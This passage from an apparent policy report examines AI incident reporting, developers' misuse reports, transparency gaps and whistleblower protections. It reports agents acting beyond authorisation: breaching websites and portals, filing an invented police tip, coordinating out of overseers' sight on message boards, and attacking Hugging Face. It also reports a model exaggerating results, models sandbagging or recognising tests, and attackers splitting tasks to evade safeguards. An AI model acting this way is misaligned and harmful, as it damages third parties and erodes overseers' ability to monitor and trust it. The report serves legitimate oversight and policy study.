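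| Visa applications, August 2025 and May 2026 | Claude submitted 20 incomplete forms | Anthropic | Anthropic | No; 19 came before SB 53 took effect |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Claude submitted an invented tip | Anthropic | Anthropic, to the police | No |
| German website, May 2026 | OpenAI agents hijacked the site | Unclear; Reuters made the link to OpenAI public | Unclear | Not in California; possibly in the EU |
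| US agency websites | OpenAI agents used the sites in unintended ways; suspected OpenAI agents made one failed attack | OpenAI; Transluce found the failed attack | Unclear; OpenAI disclosed its cases publicly | Probably not |
| Medicare portal, Australia | OpenAI agents breached the portal | Unclear | OpenAI | Not in California, on the known facts |
| Meta | AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations | Unclear; Meta disclosed it | Unclear | Not in California; possibly in the EU |
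| Google, May 2026 | A breach involving Gemini | Unclear; Google later confirmed it | Unclear | Not in California, on the known facts |

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that suffered the breaches, and the AI developers themselves. Apart from OpenAI's notice to the EU, none of the reports in the table is known to have gone to an agency that collects them by law. The 2026 incidents therefore give little support to the idea that legal duties make developers disclose incidents. They show that developers sometimes disclose without a legal duty, and that one company's disclosure can prompt others to look for incidents. It is unclear whether companies would keep looking once public attention faded.

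All four companies in the table are large American developers, and none of the cases comes from a Chinese company whose open-weight models are catching up. Anthropic could find its incidents because it kept transcripts of its own tests. The developer of an open-weight model has no transcripts from the people who downloaded it, so similar behaviour would come to light only if a user or victim noticed it.

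### How many reports agencies have received

Neither Cal OES nor the European Commission's AI Office appears to have published the number of incident reports it has received. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, Cal OES has received. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

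Unofficial counts measure different things. METR's catalogue of 44 cases includes agents that defied an ordinary user's wishes. The TechRadar commentary counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. Its author's own tally is over 80, but his company sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem looking large. These counts also rise when companies search harder, so an increase doesn't show that agents are behaving worse.

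### GovAI's recommendations

Most of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September 18 brief address weaknesses that the 2026 cases exposed. The first two would extend companies' reporting requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which is when most of the cases in the table occurred.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious events. METR's work shows the benefit, since it corrected the first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI was free not to invite anyone. Investigators would need evidence, so GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. Anthropic found most of its October cases in old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had deleted them. GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, so that people can trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Hugging Face could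 tell that its attacker was automated but not who was running it, and Transluce could only presume that OpenAI's agents had tried to attack the Education Department.

Under one of the last two recommendations, developers would have to plan fixes, regulators would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. Under the other, governments would test safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might want this protection because a candid report sets out which safeguards failed and what the engineers knew and when, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The California attorney general's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack gives other companies a reason to write cautiously. But a broad safe harbour could also protect a negligent company,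 so its limits would matter a great deal.

### Would broader duties bury agencies in trivial reports?

Anthropic's first review suggests how serious this objection could be. If every test run in which a model could have reached the internet counted as a near miss, that review alone might have produced about 141,000 reports, nearly all of them about the same kind of mistake. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent alerts already burden the people who check AI systems, and list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times.

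Counting each underlying fault once would eliminate most reports. The developer would do the sorting, as Anthropic did when it reduced 9.2 million flagged transcripts to four serious break-ins and a set of smaller cases. The TechRadar tally of 80 events in four months equals about 240 a year. The clearing house that Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed in 2024 would have 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, so an office of that size could probably manage. The tally is an uncertain guide because it includes a backlog of older events and omits most near misses.

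Letting developers sort their own incidents gives them more control over what officials see. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and its first explanation was too favourable to its models. Officials would need the power to check a sample of what a company had decided not to report.

Minor events also don't need to be reported as quickly as an attack on another company. A state could require prompt reports of serious control incidents and collect the rest in a periodic list, alongside the internal-use summaries that large developers must already send Cal OES every three months. Officials could then search the lists for patterns, such as models turning to real websites when practice sites fail, without responding to every incomplete form.

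## What developers' reports on malicious use reveal

A misuse report is a developer's published account of malicious people it has found using its models. In these cases the model usually does what a customer asked, whereas most of the incidents of 2026 involved agents acting without instruction. The developer can find these customers because their requests pass through its own service. SB 53 doesn't require misuse reports, so a developer that publishes one chooses the cases, the timing and the amount of detail.

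OpenAI has published misuse reports since early 2024. Anthropic published them in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google and Microsoft also publish threat research. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described a way of infecting people's devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic had also seen a Russian espionage group use this method.

### From a blocked request to a published case

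One investigation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further.

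They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified government authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days.

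Other investigations start with a tip. OpenAI shared information about a returning offender that led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya, and a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts. They look for shared infrastructure and check what users disclose against public sources. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions to Claude. Some attributions are much weaker. Anthropic had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

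Developers publish their reports last. The reports most useful to defenders include indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and domain names, that other organisations can search for in their own records.

Developers tell the authorities about malicious use informally. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) notes that governments and companies have fairly well-developed ways to share unclassified information about cyberattacks, but no established channel for biological threats. A company may even break export-control law by passing on weapons-related findings, so staying silent is safer. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" with security-cleared staff and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Companies would share suspicious patterns,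 high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It published its full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on November 13. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

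The attackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

A human chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and a human approved the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It kept written records so the attackers could resume work after a break or hand over access to another team.

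In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. However, Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

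Critics doubted the account because it offered little technical evidence. It listed no indicators of compromise, so other companies couldn't use it to check whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic named no victims and didn't explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. It based the 80–90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation.

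Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. Victims often want privacy, and the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to admit that its model invented results. The general claim that an agent can carry out most steps of an intrusion became easier to believe in April 2026, when AISI watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network. But the attribution to China still depends on Anthropic's word, and in September 2026 Anthropic described the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored".

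The September report suggests that the warning was right. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download attack frameworks, such as PentAGI, to reproduce much of them. Defenders who took the November report seriously had up to ten months to prepare.

The September report also has more evidence that outsiders can check. It lists indicators for many of the cyberattacks, and some of its findings match earlier work by journalists and Microsoft. According to The National (2026), an X user still complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims. That criticism is fair for the biology cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, and many of the scientific details, to protect working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm.

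### Who misuses models, and for what

The cases range from state espionage to ordinary fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, four of them probably of Chinese origin. The others include a job scam from Cambodia and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of OpenAI's February 2026 report, covers cases including romance scams, fake legal services and state-linked harassment.

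Three cases from Anthropic's September report show the variety:

- In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using stolen keys to other customers' Claude accounts. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.
- In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. They talked to at least 25,000 users, who were told that everyone on the apps was human.
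- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, set up agents to search for flaws in security products around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

These are selected cases, and Anthropic warns that they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to showing a trend. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

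Of the accounts, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools or similar resources. The 6.5% that used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had the highest average risk scores. Over the year, use of Claude shifted slightly from building malware toward work inside networks, such as finding user accounts and stealing data automatically.

Better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques, so heavy users of Claude are probably overrepresented. The risk score is Anthropic's own and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The shift towards work inside networks is more persuasive than the score because it reflects what users asked the model to do, though better detection could affect that too.

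### How much the models added

Anthropic judges a model's contribution by how much it increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Most of the attacks in its September report used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. The main change was that one person could now do work that had once needed a team. Some break-ins also went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

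More output didn't always lead to more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most drew little visible response from real readers. Weapons engineers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the rocket's test flight appears to have failed. In another biology case, a researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and Anthropic judged that its older models had given mainly clerical help.

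Such judgments are rough because a misuse report, unlike the laboratory trial of novices, has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. But a report can show that someone tried to do harm with a model and roughly how far they got, which capability tests can't.

Misuse reports also lag behind model reports. Only one of the September cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 in May 2026, when it was about a year old. Given Epoch AI's average lag of four months, an open-weight model with similar general ability probably already existed. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up by the time a developer finds people misusing a model, but officials can still learn from the report which uses attract malicious people.

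### What the developer cannot see

No misuse report shows what share of misuse the developer caught. Attackers who use stolen keys look like the legitimate customers who own them, and investigators have little to examine when a service keeps no records. A Chinese security bureau used Claude to monitor dissidents over many sessions before anyone intervened. Two of the biology cases, on venoms and toxins, went largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons. The number of published cases, like the number of reported incidents, therefore depends on how hard companies look and which of them publish.

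The largest gap in these reports is use outside the developer's own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see influence operations once they go live. It sees even less of people who run open-weight models on their own computers. They appear in misuse reports only if they also use a hosted model, so the reports can't show how many malicious users have already left hosted services.

### Actors who combine hosted and open models

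Malicious users have combined models from different developers since at least early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who used or tried to use OpenAI's models and those of another American developer. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Even when all the models are hosted, each company sees only part of the operation, so it matters that companies share their findings.

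Two of Anthropic's cases involve models that the actors ran themselves. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and connected it to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept working. The local models in both cases were probably open-weight, since closed developers rarely give customers the weights.

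Safeguards can also push users to models that the developer can't monitor. The platform behind the chikungunya request began sending biology prompts to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, and the platform's developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic did not say whether the other models were hosted or open-weight. The bird flu researcher stayed on Claude but moved to weaker versions because the filters on stronger ones blocked the work, so Anthropic could still read the requests and investigate. If the researcher had downloaded an open-weight model instead, Anthropic would not have seen those requests.

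As open-weight models improve, more users will be able to switch to downloaded models, and misuse reports will become a weaker and possibly misleading source of early warning. If half of a country's cybercriminals switched, developers might ban fewer accounts, and officials could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

For now, monitoring hosted services can reveal how capabilities reach open-weight models. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in which people linked to Alibaba extracted Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Many earlier Qwen models are open-weight. Anthropic's research suggests that this kind of copying, called distillation, can pass on dangerous biology and hacking abilities without the original model's safeguards, even when few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so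 the accusation needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, a government that learns of such copying while it is under way has reason to expect a shorter lag before open models catch up.

### Lessons that don't depend on the model

Indicators of compromise, such as addresses and domains, lose their value once attackers change them, but knowledge of attackers' methods stays useful for longer. The Russian group that Anthropic observed had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. The group could have done this with any sufficiently capable model, so defenders who know the method have a reason to watch for suspicious behaviour inside the network as well as for known malicious files.

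Several groups in these cases got access to AI by stealing customers' keys, which they used to run further attacks at the victims' expense. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems. That advice is worth following as long as attackers want hosted models, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model doesn't need a stolen key.

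## Omission, delay and favourable framing, and whistleblowers as a check

The companies that write model reports, incident reports and misuse reports also sell the models, so they have reasons to present them well. Officials can prepare for a hazard only if what they read is accurate and reasonably complete. Disclosures fail in three main ways:

- *Omission:* a model has no report, a report lacks an important test, or outsiders never hear how a company uses a model internally.
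- *Delay:* the information exists but comes out after the model does.
- *Favourable framing:* the developer picks tests, comparisons or readings of its own rules that make a model look safer than it is. Framing can also make a risk look larger than it is, which may impress customers and investors.

A company can do all of this without writing a false sentence.

### Missing reports and missing tests

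In 2025, before any American law required model reports, some companies released models without them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, its latest frontier model, without one. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. SB 53 now requires a report for every new frontier model, so such omissions should become rarer.

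The law still lets developers choose their tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what companies publish about one safeguard. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software can search this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. The paper identifies five things outsiders need to know to judge whether the safeguard works, such as how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor. By mid-October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported all five. At least one of them had reported each, so each was technically possible to report. Most of the results came from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

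The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure that scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives 41. The score fell partly because the researchers made the indicators more demanding, and many indicators cover subjects such as training data that have little to do with severe hazards. The drop in cooperation is more informative, since only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, so two of the companies whose open-weight models are catching up disclosed less than the average.

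Internal use is the largest gap. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, according to METR. A model report is due only on release, so a model that never reaches customers may never get one.

SB 53's quarterly summaries and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use, but Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies what companies should say about it. They propose that developers answer questions such as these:

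- How much more capable are the internal models than the public ones, for example at hacking?
- Do the models work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has anyone tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

The first answer would give a government the most warning, because it could reveal a jump in hacking ability before anyone outside the company can use the model. Charnock and colleagues want test scores whenever a major internal model changes, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Under current rules, a company could probably send California a summary that answers none of these questions.

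### Reports that come too late

In the best-known delay, also in 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, according to Transformer. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had dangerous capabilities or whether Google had tested for them. Google called the release experimental. It had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but some people argued that the promise set no deadline. SB 53 requires the report to come out no later than the model.

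A company can still wait a long time before telling anyone what it has seen during training. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI detected irregular behaviour by its agents, which had been leaving messages for one another on improvised boards. OpenAI described this publicly, at the Black Hat security conference, only after hundreds of agents had used such a board to organise the attack. SB 53 probably did not require earlier disclosure, but if OpenAI had told other developers in May, they could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

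### Deciding which rules apply

Safety thresholds lose much of their value if a company can decide afterwards which models they cover. In August 2025, xAI published a safety policy with an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach as California's governor was signing SB 53.

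According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. That is a poor argument, because coding models often act on their own and a dishonest agent can do more damage than a dishonest chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest or only good enough to pass.

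OpenAI faced a similar accusation after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Its Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Because SB 53 makes such a framework binding, the group was in effect accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

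OpenAI denied violating the law and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said its framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the model report. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

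Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the public model report. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have added the safeguards.

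The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. It therefore remains unclear whether SB 53 holds companies to the ordinary meaning of their frameworks or to their own interpretation of them.

### Frameworks that change without notice

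A company can avoid breaking its own rules by rewriting them. SB 53 requires it to justify a material change, but not to list every commitment it has changed. To measure how much readers miss as a result, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive safety frameworks and checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed each material change.

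Readers would have missed 64% of the changes on a strict count, which requires the account to make clear how a commitment changed, and 30% on a lenient count, which also accepts a vague mention. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict count, readers would have missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

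The general pattern is credible, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu worked alone, with no independent check of the results, and used a Claude model for the first round of classification, although Anthropic's frameworks were among those studied. However, Zhu reviewed 244 of the cases, and most of the corrections were in the companies' favour. Repeated runs with the same model also gave similar results.

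The clearest format was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change. Anthropic has published one with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of its changes. Anthropic has been less open about its Frontier Compliance Framework. That document has a list of changes covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three older texts, so nobody can check the list against them.

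A redline shows when a company has weakened a promise but doesn't stop it from doing so. Model Republic considers Anthropic's changes to its policy the most important case, because current laws can't deal with a company that changes its rules instead of breaking them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

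Nobody appears to have published an audit of any company's compliance with SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) assessed SB 53 itself and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. The independent audits that Illinois requires could eventually provide better evidence about the companies they cover.

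### Risks that look larger than they are

Exaggeration is harder to document, because a warning that seems excessive may just be early. There were two clearest examples in 2026. Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex made a precaution sound like a test result, and refusals raised Astra's adjusted scores on biology tests.

Understated risks leave defenders unprepared, while overstated risks use up money and attention. After several overstated risks, officials may ignore a correct warning.

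### Honest reports about models that recognise tests

A developer can report its results truthfully and still mislead officials if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 10% of real tasks, but in only 1% of the tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

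The developer would then publish a figure less than a third of the true one. If its next model behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The new model would look about twice as safe to readers, when it had only become better at recognising tests. Running the same tests more often would not correct the error.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed in Apollo Research's tests, whereas in the Anthropic break-ins the models treated real companies as part of an exercise.

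Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on tests of "evaluation awareness", a model's tendency to notice that someone is testing it. These results would help officials decide how far to trust a low score on other tests, but they would be incomplete because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Evidence from ordinary use, such as the old transcripts that Anthropic searched, is a useful check because most of it doesn't come from safety tests.

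### What outside investigators could not examine

Independent investigators can correct a company's account, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had invited them, and they worked on terms it had agreed to. METR's report lists the main limits:

- OpenAI set the period for study as June 26 to July 13. This left out the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
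- The investigators answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes were all out of scope.
- They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' unedited reasoning.

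OpenAI was more helpful than these terms suggest. It had planned for two days of work on its premises but allowed six. After the investigators criticised the first set of transcripts as incomplete, it supplied over a thousand more. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Some of the weaknesses had nothing to do with OpenAI's restrictions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though about 5% of the attacking agents had used that model. They found that its readings of the agents' behaviour were often charitable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands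 by its conclusions.

The resulting account details what the agents did but includes little about what the company knew. Calvin told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". That question is the important one for early warning, because a company that ignored its own alerts would not have passed them on to a government. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records with little success, according to Mission Local. A coalition of 15 states was also demanding more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

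Companies have sometimes given outsiders wider access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it extensive non-public information for a study it published in May 2026. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. Companies can admit investigators before an emergency, though they can still refuse.

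Few governments could do this checking themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Why companies say they hold back

The most convincing reason for omitting details is security, which is why OpenAI did not name the products that Astra had broken into. A full description of a company's safeguards could also help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get round them. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the law allows redactions on security grounds, including national security.

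Trade secrets are a legitimate concern too. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may infer its strategy and speed up their own work. But a company could also use the trade secret exemption to hide something merely embarrassing, and no California agency routinely reads the unredacted version.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving the public a general summary and sharing the details with regulators and trusted outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes that independent auditors with secure access to non-public information check developers' safety claims. The auditors would state their level of assurance so that readers know what they must take on trust. Charnock and colleagues concede that neither summaries nor confidentiality can fully protect the reputation of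 a company with bad practices, but this is a weak reason for secrecy because those are the practices officials most need to know about.

The pace of development is the least persuasive excuse for a late report. A developer chooses its own release date, so it can finish the report first, even if difficult tests take time and computing power and competitors may release models every few weeks. The excuse is stronger for internal models, which change constantly, so periodic reports suit them better than a separate report on each version.

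### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Employees may know about a missing test or an ignored alert long before an auditor does. They also risk their jobs and may have signed agreements not to speak. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Three measures now protect employees who speak out, or would do so:

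| | Who is protected | What they may report | Where they may report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the press in limited cases |
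| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws that could let someone steal an AI system; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial danger | Federal regulators, Congress, or the company |

SB 53 bans contracts that stop these employees from making protected disclosures, and it bans retaliation against employees who make them. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can award legal fees and order a company to stop retaliating, and such an order stays in force during an appeal, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

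Large frontier developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and pass reports to senior officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity protects the employee only if the company can't guess who sent the report, and in a small testing team it may be able to.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions could expose failures that its incident rules miss. For example, a tester might learn that her company has left a failed bioweapons test out of a model report. If no critical safety incident has occurred, the company has nothing to report to Cal OES. But the omission may make the published report misleading, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the law. The tester can take the evidence to the attorney general. She can do the same if she knows that the company has ignored its own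 safety framework.

SB 53 protects only "covered employees", which would exclude a colleague in marketing who noticed the same omission and an outside tester working for another company. California's general whistleblower law may help the colleague, since it protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. It also does not protect reports of dangers below the catastrophic scale unless the company has broken the law, so an employee who wanted to warn the state about the message boards in May might have had no protection under it.

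The European rules protect more people and, in some circumstances, allow them to go public. The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. It is doubtful that these rules help someone who works in California for an American company much, because the directive takes effect through EU countries' national laws. Grassley's bill would help such employees most. It would also let them report weak protection of model weights, which SB 53's incident rules do not cover until a theft leads to injury.

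### What employees have brought out

Since 2025, employees have mostly spoken out in public and about the general direction of AI development. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for development to slow down. Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February 2026, and in September another of its researchers resigned publicly over safety concerns. Officials can learn from such actions that insiders are worried, but not what hazards a hospital or a power company could prepare for.

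More specific information came from employees who spoke with their company's permission. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to METR in some depth, and several people told it that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. This helped METR understand the attack, but OpenAI had already described the boards in its own presentation. An employee who wanted to contradict the company would have been in a much harder position.

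None of the flawed disclosures in 2025 and 2026 described here is known to have come to light through a legal whistleblower channel. Outsiders found most of them by comparing public documents, such as xAI's policy with its model's test score and OpenAI's framework with its safeguards. This works only when a company has published both documents, so it can't reveal a test that a company ran but never mentioned.

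The legal channels also appear to have no public record of use, so it is unclear whether employees have made confidential reports or whether any led to investigations. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual information about whistleblower reports in 2027, when the state's other annual reviews under the law also begin (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees don't trust the channel.

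## Who uses the disclosures in official risk assessments

Officials who receive a company's disclosure can cite it as evidence in an assessment, use it to choose what to test, or base a decision on it, such as restricting a model. Citing the disclosure spreads its information furthest, but this protects people only if a reader acts on it. Testing is the best check on the company because it gives the agency its own result.

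### Company evidence in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most widely shared official interpretation of company disclosures. Over 100 experts contributed to this scientific review, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, but some governments present it as scientific information for policymakers, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources does. In countries without their own testing institute, it may be the main way findings in system cards reach ministries.

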